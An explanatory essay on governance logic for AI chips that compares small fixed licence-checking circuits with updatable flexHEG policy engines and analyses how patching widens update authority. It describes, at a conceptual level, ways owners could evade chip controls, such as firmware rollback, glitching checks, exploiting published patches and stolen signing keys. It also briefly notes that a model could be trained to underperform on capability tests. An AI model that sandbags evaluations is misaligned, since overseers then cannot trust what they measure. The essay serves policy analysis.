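# Bugs, patches and update authority in AI chip governance logic: small fixed rules or rich rules that can be changed

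## What governance logic on an AI chip is and who can change it

Governance logic is code or circuitry, on or beside an AI chip, that verifies or restricts how people use the chip. AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic behind AI models, and data centres link them by the thousand to train and run those models. A few firms design the most advanced chips, and a small number of allied countries control the supply chain that makes them, so governments use access to chips to influence who can develop advanced AI. American export controls are the main example. After a sale, however, a government depends on paperwork and inspections to learn where a chip went or what its owner did with it, and smugglers have got round both. Several researchers have therefore proposed putting part of the control on the chip itself.

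Governance logic on a chip can be a small, fixed circuit that does one check for as long as the hardware lasts, or a rich program that applies whatever rules someone has written for it. Small logic is easier to get right, but any mistake in it stays until the chip is scrapped. Rich logic will almost certainly contain mistakes, so somebody must be able to send corrections, and whoever can do that can usually send other changes too. The risk depends on what an update can change and who has to approve it, and both follow from how the chip starts up.

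### How a chip starts

When a processor powers on, it fetches its first instructions from a fixed address. On most modern chips with meaningful security, that address is in mask ROM, a memory whose contents are set in the chip's physical layout at manufacture. Not even the manufacturer can rewrite it afterwards. The short program stored there loads the first piece of firmware (the low-level software that operates a device's hardware) from rewritable memory and checks whether the chip may run it.

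The chip tests firmware by checking its digital signature. The manufacturer holds a pair of mathematically linked numbers. It keeps one, the signing key, secret and uses it to compute a signature for each firmware release. Every chip carries a copy of the other, the public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. The mask-ROM code computes a short fingerprint of the firmware and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that fingerprint. If even one bit of the firmware has changed, the test fails. If the test succeeds, the chip runs the firmware, which checks the next and larger piece of software in the same way, and so on up to the full operating software. Engineers call this sequence a boot chain. It starts with the mask-ROM code, which nothing checks.

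A valid signature proves who approved the code, not that the code is correct, and it does not expire. If a manufacturer fixes a security flaw in version 2 by shipping version 3, version 2 still has a valid signature, so an attacker can reload it to bring the flaw back. Rollback protection prevents this, usually with fuses, which are on-chip elements that can be set once and never reset. Each signed release contains a version number, and the chip burns a fuse when the manufacturer retires an old release. Once three fuses are burned, the boot code will not run any version below 3. Manufacturers also use fuses to store the public key or a fingerprint of it and, on some chips, to make small corrections to the mask ROM's behaviour.

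The trusted computing base of a security claim is all the hardware and code that must be correct for the claim to hold. The claim that the manufacturer signed the first firmware to run has a small trusted computing base, made up of the mask ROM, the circuit that does the signature arithmetic, and the fuses. The manufacturer must also keep the signing key secret, which no circuit can guarantee. A claim about what the chip is doing an hour later has a much larger trusted computing base, because a bug in any stage that has run since could have let an attacker in.

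Much of this machinery already exists. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found many of the necessary features on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA. iPhones, for instance, use them to block unauthorised applications. The report also warned that chipmakers do not typically build the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. This weakness matters more for governance logic than for ordinary computer security, where a machine's owner wants its protections to work. The owner of a governed chip may be the attacker, with physical access and no particular deadline.

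### From one check to a policy engine

The simplest governance logic applies a single rule, that a chip stops or slows without a current operating licence, which is a signed, time-limited permission. CNAS proposed a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip that would block the chip unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. To check a licence, the logic only has to verify the signature, confirm that the licence names this particular chip, and compare a date or a count of remaining operations with a limit. If an investigator finds that a chip went to a smuggler, the regulator signs no further licences for it, and the chip stops when the last one runs out. Even smaller versions have been proposed, such as James Petrie's embedded off-switch, which repeats the check in thousands of tiny blocks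 across the chip.

A cap on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a different sort of rule because a chip can't apply it by counting only its own operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. One NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and would need more than three hundred years to reach that threshold, but ten thousand of them could reach it in about twelve days. The logic therefore has to identify which chips are working on the same model, add up their operations without double counting, and distinguish training from other work.

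The best-known design for rules of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for ARIA, a British government research funder. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a second, general-purpose processor called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could read them, encrypt them and sign statements about them. Guarantee processors in different devices would exchange authenticated messages, so a whole cluster could prove that a training run stayed under a given number of operations without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model.

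Verification is the core of the design and enforcement is optional. If the parties want enforcement, the guarantee processor runs a policy engine, which is governance logic that reads and applies rules written in a language, unlike a simple circuit that does one fixed check. The rules it currently applies are its ruleset. One rule might stop any training run above the cap. Petrie and colleagues also imagine a rule that has devices test a model's capabilities during training and halt the run if it scores too high. They concede that nobody yet knows how to make such tests robust against a developer who trains the model to underperform.

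If someone attacks the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the device's secrets, including the private key it uses to sign its claims, and can optionally blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. They wanted at least one destructive function that the people who write the device's software could not control.

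The two example rules have very different trusted computing bases. For the expired licence, a signature check, a counter and a key are nearly all of it. For the compute cap, it includes the guarantee processor, its operating software, the policy engine, the text of the rules, the protocol between devices, and the enclosure of every device in the cluster. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of the proposals, Ansari (2026) adds that a single guarantee processor is easier to harden physically than blocks scattered over a chip but creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much performance would be lost by routing all of a chip's traffic through one. A cheaper option between these extremes would use the H100's existing counters for operations, bandwidth and power, with extra logic to stop the chip at a maximum set by its licence. Ansari considers this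 the weakest option against a determined adversary, because firmware can access those counters and NVIDIA designed them for debugging.

### What an update can change

The update authority is the person, company or group of states whose signatures a chip requires before it accepts new code or rules. On today's chips, that is normally the manufacturer. Petrie and colleagues leave the choice open for flexHEG. The authority could range from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states, which could approve updates by a k-of-n rule (an update needs signatures from any k of n named parties).

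A patch fixes a bug without changing the intended rules, while a rule change alters them. The boot code cannot distinguish the two because it checks only the update's signature. In the flexHEG outline, the same firmware update would carry both security fixes and any changes to the ruleset. Guarantee processors might have to install such an update about every three months or else block the chip.

The layer of the logic that an update can change is therefore a better guide to the power it confers than the update's purpose.

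| Layer | What it contains | An example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | A number, date or name inside an existing rule | The compute cap falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations |
| Ruleset | The rules that the policy engine currently applies | A new rule demands a safety test before any run above the cap |
| Policy engine | The program that reads the rules and applies them | A fix to code that counted some operations twice |
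| Fixed base | Mask ROM, circuits, and keys in fuses that the maker has locked | None after manufacture |

An authority that can update only parameters has narrow power, though it could still turn the chip off by setting the number of permitted operations to zero. A designer can narrow this power further by making the circuit accept only values within a set range. An authority that can update the ruleset can do only what the rule language can express, so it cannot make the engine copy out a customer's data if the language has no way to express that. An authority that can update the policy engine has no such limit, because the engine determines what the rules mean. A new engine could report a cap of 10²⁵ and ignore it, or include a new instruction for copying out data.

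The fixed base is the part that no update can alter. It matters to the other three because it determines which signatures the chip accepts, and because any limits a designer places there also bind the update authority. Fuses for correcting mask ROM are a partial exception, but a manufacturer can fit only a limited number, and each works once.

Not every chip has all four layers. A pure licence-checking circuit has no ruleset or policy engine, so it can only be sent new licences. Ordinary AI chips have no governance rules, but their firmware accepts signed updates. As a first step, CNAS proposed sending exported chips a firmware update with an early form of operating licence. This would add a limit to chips that buyers already own, through the same channel that delivers bug fixes.

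### Where things stand in December 2026

FlexHEG-style enforcement remains a proposal. Ansari sorted 20 hardware-level mechanisms by function (monitoring, verification, enforcement) and rated each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The most deployable mechanisms largely work off the chip, such as cloud providers' billing records and coarse monitoring of a data centre's power use. Ansari puts on-chip metering of compute in the third class, for technically plausible ideas without a working prototype, and hardware-embedded enforcement among the least mature mechanisms. These ratings are one researcher's readings of published proposals and use the more conservative figure where the literature disagreed, so they are weak evidence about work inside chip companies. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to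 build its security module. Ansari, drawing on the same line of work, adds another four years before enough chips in the field would have it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant of flexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, offers software that reports on chips but does not enforce rules on them. In December 2025 it first described the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, as an opt-in tool that customers install themselves and that cannot change a chip's configuration. The tool is mainly a program that runs on the host, the server that houses the chips. NVIDIA explained how the tool's integrity check works at the general release in 2026. The chip measures its own firmware and signs the measurements, and an NVIDIA server compares them with reference values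 from when the company built that firmware. The customer's dashboard then shows a pass or a fail, but a chip that fails keeps computing. The check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for some customers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI to use the tool to verify the location and identity of their chips, and will continue to inspect customer sites after delivery. NVIDIA said the tool currently covers more than 100,000 chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalty for providers that do not comply, and nothing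 on the chip imposes one.

NVIDIA has long objected to anything stronger. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because such features would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). NVIDIA has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but the technical concern is still valid, because logic that can stop a chip is a target for anyone who wants to stop it.

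American legislation, like Fleet Intelligence, is moving toward locating chips and away from controlling them. The Chip Security Act, which its sponsors introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a mechanism on exported AI chips that detects diversion to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal experience, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that on-site inspections are only one of about four permitted mechanisms and that Commerce would choose among them. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* for the annual defence bill. Nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. Under those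 terms, a location check that runs on the chip would have to be in firmware or software, which signed updates can change.

The act is not yet law. After a Senate hearing on 3 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders had approved adding the act to the final defence bill, and that the last committee chairman whose consent they needed had agreed. Her unnamed sources described only minimal changes to the bills. Congress had not yet released the text or voted on it, so it is unclear whether the June limits will survive.

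Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the act, wants to go further. The act would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it, according to Infobae's account of his interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

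## The argument that patching defeats the limits on the update authority

Governments and chip buyers are more likely to accept governance logic if limits bind the update authority too. The ruleset is the natural place for such limits. It could forbid, for instance, any update that makes a chip report its location. One argument holds that the need to fix bugs undoes them:

1. Flexible governance needs rich logic, because nobody can foresee which rules AI will call for over a chip's life.
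2. Rich logic ships with bugs.
3. Someone has to fix bugs in enforcement on chips already sold, or the owners can use them to escape the rules.
4. A fix to the policy engine can alter everything above it, including what each rule means in practice.
5. The power to fix the engine therefore exceeds the power that the ruleset grants.

This argument can be called the patching paradox. ServiceNow (2018), a business-software company, used the same phrase for an unrelated claim about corporate security, that hiring more security staff does not by itself make a firm safer.

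### The support for each premise

The need for rich logic goes back to the first outline of flexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo, calls for giving decision-makers "maximum flexibility" without new hardware, and concludes that the on-chip processor should use general-purpose computation to decide whether a workload complies. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the engineering part of the flexHEG report, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work on built-in guarantee hardware until the new chips displace older ones in frontier AI development. A rule that needed its own circuit could take as long to deploy.

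Petrie and Aarne's sketch of a compute cap shows how easily bugs get in. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back with a label giving the total as 3,000. If chip A adds that label to its own count, it records 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each device keep a separate entry for every chip that contributed. They also found a subtler problem. A chip that sends out a long result in pieces attaches its log at the start, so any operations it performs while still sending can affect the later pieces without appearing in the log. They caught both errors on paper, in a single rule. How many such errors would survive into a finished product depends on bug rates in logic of similar complexity. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the part of the report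 on treaties, Aarne and Petrie (2025) plan for some and suggest that the earliest firmware might expire after a month, so that fixes spread quickly.

The owner of a governed chip may prefer that a flaw go unfixed. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a software flaw that would let one state free a very large number of its chips from the rules at once while its rivals' chips stayed bound. Breaking into enclosures takes labour on every device, but a software exploit takes almost no effort to repeat. So an authority that cares about the rules can hardly leave such a flaw unpatched.

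An update that fixes the engine can also change everything above it, because chips check only the signatures on an update. In Petrie and Aarne's example code for k-of-n approval, those signatures cover the whole firmware file, so an update can also replace the approval code or the list of parties. If any five of seven states can approve an update, five of them can sign one that removes the other two from the list.

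Dalrymple (2025), who first proposed flexHEG, asked in the talk *flexHEG* for devices to have "a quorum to change the quorum", so that one government or a few could start a scheme and add more states later without making new chips. The same mechanism would also let a broad scheme shrink.

### One rule, enforced in two places

Suppose a group of states agrees that no update may make the chip report its location, perhaps because some fear that a map of their data centres would help an enemy. The designers can enforce this rule in the policy engine or in the fixed base.

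If the engine enforces the rule, it inspects each new ruleset and rejects any that contains an instruction to report location. This works against ruleset updates. Then somebody finds a bug in the engine, perhaps the double counting above, and the update authority signs a new engine that corrects the count and leaves out the inspection. The chip installs it because the signatures are valid, and nobody has had to forge one or break into anything. The text of the rule may still be there, but nothing applies it.

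If the fixed base enforces the rule, a new engine cannot remove it. But before loading each new engine, the base has to determine whether that engine would report the chip's location. No general method can do this reliably for arbitrary code.

The reason is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns what a program does when it runs, not what its text looks like. If some programs show a given behaviour and others don't, no procedure can take any program and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether that program shows it. The location rule illustrates this. For any program P, someone can write a second program that runs P with its output switched off and then, if P finishes, transmits the chip's location. A perfect detector of location reports would therefore also reveal, for every P, whether P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no test can determine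 this for every program, because someone could write a program that applies the test to itself and then does the opposite of what the test predicted.

The theorem describes idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real chip has a finite number of possible states, which a checker could in principle search, but a processor with one megabyte of memory has more than 2 to the power of eight million of them, too many to search in practice. More importantly, the theorem only rules out a checker that is right about every program. A checker can still reject any update that it cannot show to be harmless. It will never let a location report through, but it will also reject some harmless patches, and probably more of them as the engine grows.

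Even a cautious checker needs a definition of "reporting location", which is hard to write. An overview by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describes how a trusted server could locate a chip by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near. An update that makes the chip answer identity checks promptly would therefore reveal its rough position, typically to the level of a country, even with no mention of location in the code. A definition broad enough to catch this could easily forbid ordinary communication too.

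That leaves the base with checks that do not require it to predict what arbitrary code will do:

- **Signatures** show who approved an update and nothing about its effects.
- **A narrow format**, such as a table of numbers that must each fall within a set range, leaves an update no means of expressing new behaviour.
- **A proof supplied with the update** would be a formal, machine-readable demonstration that the new code never reports location. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because the authority has to find the proof and the base only has to check each step. The base needs just a small proof checker, but somebody must still have defined the forbidden behaviour correctly.

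Petrie and Aarne themselves mention Rice's theorem when discussing customers' workloads. They are unsure how much it matters there, because a guarantee processor can log the operations a chip performs instead of predicting them from the code. A fixed base could similarly monitor the device's outgoing messages. It would detect a location report sent openly but could miss one hidden in the timing of ordinary traffic or inside an encrypted message.

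### What the flexHEG designers concluded

Dalrymple originally envisioned flexHEG with a ruleset that restricted later rulesets, so that no update could require devices to send information back to an authority. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, discuss this vision in the first appendix to their overview. The device would have had no software bugs and perfect physical protection, and governments could have trusted it to enforce the rules without knowing who owned a chip or where it was.

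Petrie and colleagues concluded that restricting future updates is most likely infeasible, at least in early versions. It would require a formal language for writing rules, with exact definitions of ideas such as "phoning home" and "adding a backdoor", and a bottom layer of firmware to enforce the restrictions. The language would have to be general enough for rules that nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough for people to work out what would count as a backdoor. The bottom layer would have to be correct from the start, because no update could alter it. Petrie and colleagues also doubt that the people with the power to set rules would choose to limit their own power, even if the technology allowed it.

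Some limits are harder to define than a ban on phoning home. Aarne and Petrie consider a ban on rulesets that favour or disadvantage particular states. A rule that slows down one type of chip would look neutral on paper, even if a single country owned most of those chips. They see no clear way to write a restriction that would reliably exclude such rules.

Two months before the overview appeared, Dalrymple's talk listed irreversible limits on later policies as a requirement for a flexHEG. The two positions are compatible if the talk set a goal and the overview assessed what early versions could achieve. But such a limit has the same weakness as small fixed logic. Petrie and Aarne point out that it needs a part that no update can modify, and that a security flaw in a permanent fallback version could be repaired only if users cooperated. Ratchets (rules that can only become more permissive)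 and baseline rulesets would carry that risk.

### Five ways in which patching widens authority

The power an authority holds is everything its signature could make a chip do, and the power it uses is what it has made chips do. An authority could hold great power for decades and sign only honest repairs. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, treats whoever has the licence-signing key that the chips trust as the governance authority, and custody of that key as one of the assumptions on which the whole scheme rests. The scope, frequency, speed, secrecy and compulsion of patching all widen authority, but they affect the power held and the power used differently.

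**Scope** widens, as in the location example, because an authority that may repair the engine is no longer limited to what the rule language can express. The authority has this added power from the day the chip ships, even if it never signs a dishonest patch.

Forcing owners to install patches also adds to the authority's power. In the scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, each operating licence also specifies the oldest firmware version still allowed, and a chip with older firmware stops. An owner who dislikes a patch can then refuse it only by giving up the chip. The authority can also shut a chip down by withholding a licence renewal. Petrie and colleagues note that this is the only reliable way to do so remotely, since the owner could block any message telling the chip to stop. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because many states would not accept one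 party having that leverage over them. He found proposals to require the consent of several independent jurisdictions, but none worked out in detail. Use of this power is also hard to observe, because the authority only has to withhold a renewal.

**Frequent patching** creates more occasions to use the signing power, though it doesn't expand what each signature can authorize. A chip that must take new firmware every three months gets 20 updates in five years, and one on a monthly schedule gets 60. Any of these updates could include a rule change among the repairs. Reviewers have to read each one, and they will probably read the fortieth less carefully than the first.

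**Secrecy** mostly affects how much of its power the authority uses, because it makes misuse harder to detect. People who find a security flaw usually keep it private until a fix is out, to keep attackers from exploiting it. Once the authority publishes a patch for a governed chip, an owner who wants to escape the rules can compare it with the old code, find the flaw and exploit it until the current licence runs out, which could be up to three months later. The authority therefore has a legitimate reason to hide what a patch does, at least for a while, even though the flexHEG designers want everything open to public audit. During that time only a few people can tell whether a patch also changes the rules. Dalrymple's requirements leave a similar but smaller gap, because he wants the authority to disclose its policies but would let them contain confidential data, for example for testing a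 model's cyber abilities.

A state that secretly knows of a flaw can also gain power by refusing to sign updates. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that bypasses the rules on its own chips and then withholds its signature from every update. If updates need unanimous approval, its rivals cannot change the rules that still bind them. If the rivals' firmware also expires, their chips stop working while the state's own chips keep running.

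Pressure to update quickly can weaken the limits on both policy updates and engine patches. Dalrymple wanted devices to be able to receive new policies about every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. A flaw under active attack would create similar pressure for fast engine patches. Several governments can hardly review code in ten minutes, so an emergency route has to use fewer signatures or a shorter review. If it needs, say, two of seven signatures where the normal route needs five, any two of the seven states hold the full power at all times, because the chip cannot check whether there is an emergency. Keeping all five signatures and shortening the review leaves the power with the same states but makes a harmful update more likely to get through.

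### How far the argument reaches

Patching would strictly contradict the limits on the update authority only if every bug fix required the power to replace the whole engine, and many fixes need less. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a whole-system update might need a supermajority of the approving parties, while a smaller majority could change a file of parameters within a specified range. For example, an engine might use a table to decide how many operations each type of instruction counts for, and one entry might be wrong. The fixed base could accept a new table after checking that it has the right length and that no entry has changed by more than a tenth, and a patch of this kind could not make the chip report its location.

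It could not repair the double counting between chips A and B either, because that error is in the program's logic. Narrow patches work for mistakes that the designer anticipated well enough to leave room for a correction. Wider patches fix more bugs but give the authority more power. *Resourced Authority* proposes a related limit, a maximum compute budget, enforced on the chip, that no licence can exceed. But the paper describes the layer that enforces the maximum as programmable, so the maximum is firm only if updates cannot change that layer.

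Dalrymple disputes the premise that rich logic ships with bugs. He argues that HACMS, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, showed that software can be made free of exploitable bugs through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. A policy engine verified in this way might never need a patch. Dalrymple concedes that much work remains, such as writing and verifying NVIDIA drivers for seL4, a small verified operating-system core. A proof also covers only what the specification contains, so a verified engine would still apply a bad definition of "training run" exactly as written. If the definition was in the ruleset, the authority could correct it with a ruleset update, without access to the engine. Verification could therefore narrow the gap between the power to fix and the power to set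 rules, even if it did not remove every mistake.

The location rule can also be protected physically. Dalrymple requires every core function of a flexHEG device to work over a one-way link, which lets data in but not out. An owner who installed such a link could receive updates, and the device could send nothing back, whatever its firmware did. A forced update could get around this by stopping the chip until an outside server received a reply. The protection therefore depends on whether the authority can compel updates.

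The argument is much weaker where updates are voluntary. An owner who finds that a patch adds location reporting can keep the old version, so the authority can't use its extra scope without the owner's consent. Petrie and colleagues think the best way to preserve the spirit of the original vision is probably to use flexHEG for verification, perhaps with voluntary commitments by owners, and to have no way to force updates. The chip would then prove claims about its use and report its firmware version, and whoever relied on the proof could decide whether that version was good enough.

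If updates are voluntary, an owner can decline a patch that closes a hole it is exploiting. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that quietly delays an update until its rivals have installed it. If the chips have rollback protection, the rivals cannot return to the old firmware, and for a time only the delaying state can break the new rules. Owners may also be less free to refuse than they appear, because a government could require the update by law, or treaty partners could reject proofs from older firmware. An owner could still contest the law or its partners' demands while its chips kept running.

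## The case for small fixed logic that is never patched

The patching paradox starts from the premise that governance needs rich logic. A designer can reject that premise and build logic so small that nobody expects to patch it. The chip then needs no update key for its governance logic, so nobody can misuse one.

The most detailed design of this kind is in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) by James Petrie, who leads compute security work at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. His earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), proposed a licence check in firmware, which he thought existing chips could support within a year. He later moved the check into circuits because a firmware version has single points of failure that a skilled physical attacker could target. His design can support the case against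 patching, but he does not make that case himself or discuss updates to the circuits.

### One security block

Petrie's design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across an AI chip. Each controls a simple piece of logic that the chip cannot work without, such as an adder or a switch that sends data left or right based on the first bit of its address. That logic runs only while the block's stored usage allowance is above zero.

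1. When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero.
2. Each block generates a nonce, a number meant for use only once. It consists of 128 random bits from a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates with slightly unpredictable timing.
3. The chip's owner passes the nonces to the licence issuer, which might be a national regulator or a group of states.
4. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for each nonce with its private key.
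5. The block checks the signature against a public key hardwired in mask ROM. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation of the controlled logic subtracts one. At zero the logic halts, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

The nonce stops an owner from reusing a saved licence. Petrie assumes that the issuer has signed 36 trillion licences, roughly what a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use in five years at two licences per block a day. On that assumption, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about one in 10²⁵. The block only checks signatures, so it holds no secret for an attacker to extract.

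The signature check takes up most of the block. A compact circuit for ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, needs about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100.

Chipmakers already sell something similar for commercial reasons. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point to Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. Intel On Demand shows that a vendor can ship licence checks in a commercial product, but it provides little evidence of how well they would resist a smuggler with access to a laboratory.

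### Redundancy in place of patches

Petrie's blocks can't be patched, so the design relies on redundancy to keep working despite any flaws left in them. An attacker who disables one block gains nothing, because the others still run down to zero. To use the chip, the attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them. A brief voltage disturbance that makes one circuit skip its check would have to succeed thousands of times.

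Thousands of identical blocks do not help if their shared design is flawed. Petrie therefore suggests putting several designs on the same chip, each depending on something different.

| Block design | What the licence proves | What the design avoids | Its own weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main design | The issuer signed this random nonce | Secrets on the chip | A break in the signature scheme, or random numbers that repeat |
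| Licence counter | The issuer signed the block's identity number and its current licence count | Random numbers | Each licence permanently sets one fuse, and an attacker might cut the voltage that does this |
| Shared key | The issuer holds the same 256-bit key as the block | Public-key cryptography | An attacker could try to read the key from the chip |
| Shared secret bits | The issuer knows the bits that the nonce asks for | All cryptography | Each licence reveals part of the secret |

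The last design works like a long list of passwords. The manufacturer writes 10,000 secret bits into the block and gives the issuer a copy. Each nonce picks out 50 positions, and a valid licence must contain the bits at those positions. With about 100 licences over five years, an eavesdropper learns at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. On average, the eavesdropper would then know 25 of the next 50 bits and need up to 2²⁵ attempts to guess the rest. If the block forces a delay of one second per attempt, trying every combination takes about a year.

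If a quantum computer broke ECDSA while the chips were in use, attackers could forge licences for every block of the main design. The shared-key and secret-bit blocks would still halt, so the chips would stay locked without an update. But each such break would permanently remove a layer of protection, because only new hardware can replace a cryptographic method built into a circuit, as Ansari notes. A patchable chip could switch to a new signature scheme and recover its full strength.

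Redundancy protects against forged licences, but it also makes the chip more likely to reject valid ones. Imagine a chip with four block designs, each with an independent 1% chance of a flaw that accepts forged licences and a 1% chance of a flaw that rejects valid ones. An attacker could unlock the chip only if all four designs had the first kind of flaw, a one in 100 million chance. But a single design that rejects valid licences stops the chip for its rightful owner, and the chance of at least one such flaw is about 4%. Factory tests would catch most of these flaws, but not one that takes years to appear. In the licence-counter design, Petrie's estimate of 2,000 fuses is enough for daily licences for about five and a half years. But every restart sets the allowance back to zero, so a chip that restarts once a day could use two licences a day and run out of fuses in under three years, after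 which it would stop permanently and nobody could patch it.

### Flaws that every block shares

Petrie analyses two logical flaws, the reuse of old licences and a workload that runs only on parts of the chip that no block controls. He prevents the first with unique nonces. For the second, he recommends auditing the chip's layout to confirm that several blocks control every path for data and computation. He adds that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate use, and that engineers can reduce this risk with the methods they already use for a chip's many other components. All of these measures come before manufacture. If the audit misses a path, owners can use it on every chip of that generation until the hardware wears out, as has happened with flaws in the unchangeable boot code of phones and consoles.

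Even with a circuit this small, the designers can make a mistake in the specification, and every version of the block that the engineers build will then contain it. For example, the allowance in Petrie's design falls with each operation, not with time. A regulator might think of a licence as lasting a week, but a chip that stays powered on and idle would keep its allowance for months. If an owner built up a reserve this way before a dispute with the issuer, diverse cryptography would not help, because all the blocks would be counting correctly.

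The issuer could compensate for this error without changing the chip by granting smaller allowances. This works for any mistake that makes a licence allow too much, but not for a path that no block controls, because the owner can use that path without a licence.

Theft of the signing key is harder to recover from. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, name forged licences as a major risk for any scheme of this type, and a thief with the real key can sign as many licences as they like. With updatable logic, the update authority could replace the public key and make the stolen one useless. With fixed logic, the public key is part of the chip's physical layout and can't be replaced. Petrie proposes requiring several parties to cooperate in signing, keeping the keys in dedicated secure hardware, and using a different key for each batch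 of chips so that a stolen key unlocks only one batch. Shared-key and secret-bit blocks help only if the thief does not also get the issuer's copies of their secrets.

Losing the key would be just as permanent, since no one could sign another licence and every chip would stop. Petrie suggests keeping several encrypted backups in different places, but each backup gives a thief another target. A designer could allow signed updates to the public key and nothing else. That would fix both problems but bring back a very limited update authority.

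### Who decides when the chip can't

The main objection to the off-switch is that a counter can encode almost no policy. The block checks whether the issuer approved some amount of work, and everything else about the decision happens off the chip. Petrie treats how issuers should decide as outside the paper's scope.

A cap on training compute shows how much small fixed logic leaves for the issuer to decide. An issuer could keep a company from training a model above 10²⁵ operations by granting it only that much allowance in total. But this would also stop the company from training ten permitted models of 2 × 10²⁴ operations each, or from serving many customers with a small model. The issuer cannot tell from the nonces which of these the company is doing, so it has to believe the company, inspect it, or refuse it more allowance. A policy engine would instead apply a written rule to the same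 facts.

In the scheme Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, a central authority sets quotas and has discretion to approve or deny renewals according to "current risk levels, legal status, or compliance with AI safety protocols". These may be sensible grounds, but the chip cannot check them, so it cannot distinguish a refusal over a trade dispute from one over a dangerous model. In *'Kill switch'* (2026), a column for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Sharma writes that chips someone can disable remotely are a risk to national sovereignty, but also that there is no widely documented case of a company such as NVIDIA, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it disabled chips already sold because of an export-control violation. The worry so far is therefore about what an issuer could do.

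Defenders of small logic can accept all this and argue that the issuer's power is the least dangerous kind. A licence can only raise a number. The issuer cannot send a message that makes a block copy out a customer's data or quietly change the result of a calculation, and Petrie makes preventing both a security goal. If the issuer refuses a licence, the owner will know, because the chips stop within days. The public may still hear nothing if neither side talks about it, but even the owner might not notice a hostile update to a policy engine.

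Small logic also makes these claims easier to check. Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips to look for hidden changes. Since nobody can alter the blocks later, the result stays valid for as long as the hardware lasts, whereas every firmware update to a policy engine requires a new review. This matters if rival states have to accept the same chips. In 2024 CNAS argued that countries would need to coordinate so that all cutting-edge AI chips contained such mechanisms, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

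The blocks could still leak data through their nonces, which have to leave the chip. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of output and concedes that this could worry operators of data centres with no outside connection. (Ten thousand separate 128-bit nonces would total 160 kilobytes.) Random-looking output could hide stolen data, and an owner could not tell the difference. The licence-counter design avoids this because its nonce is only an identity number and a count. An issuer that kept its own count could work out the next nonce and send a licence without receiving anything from the chip.

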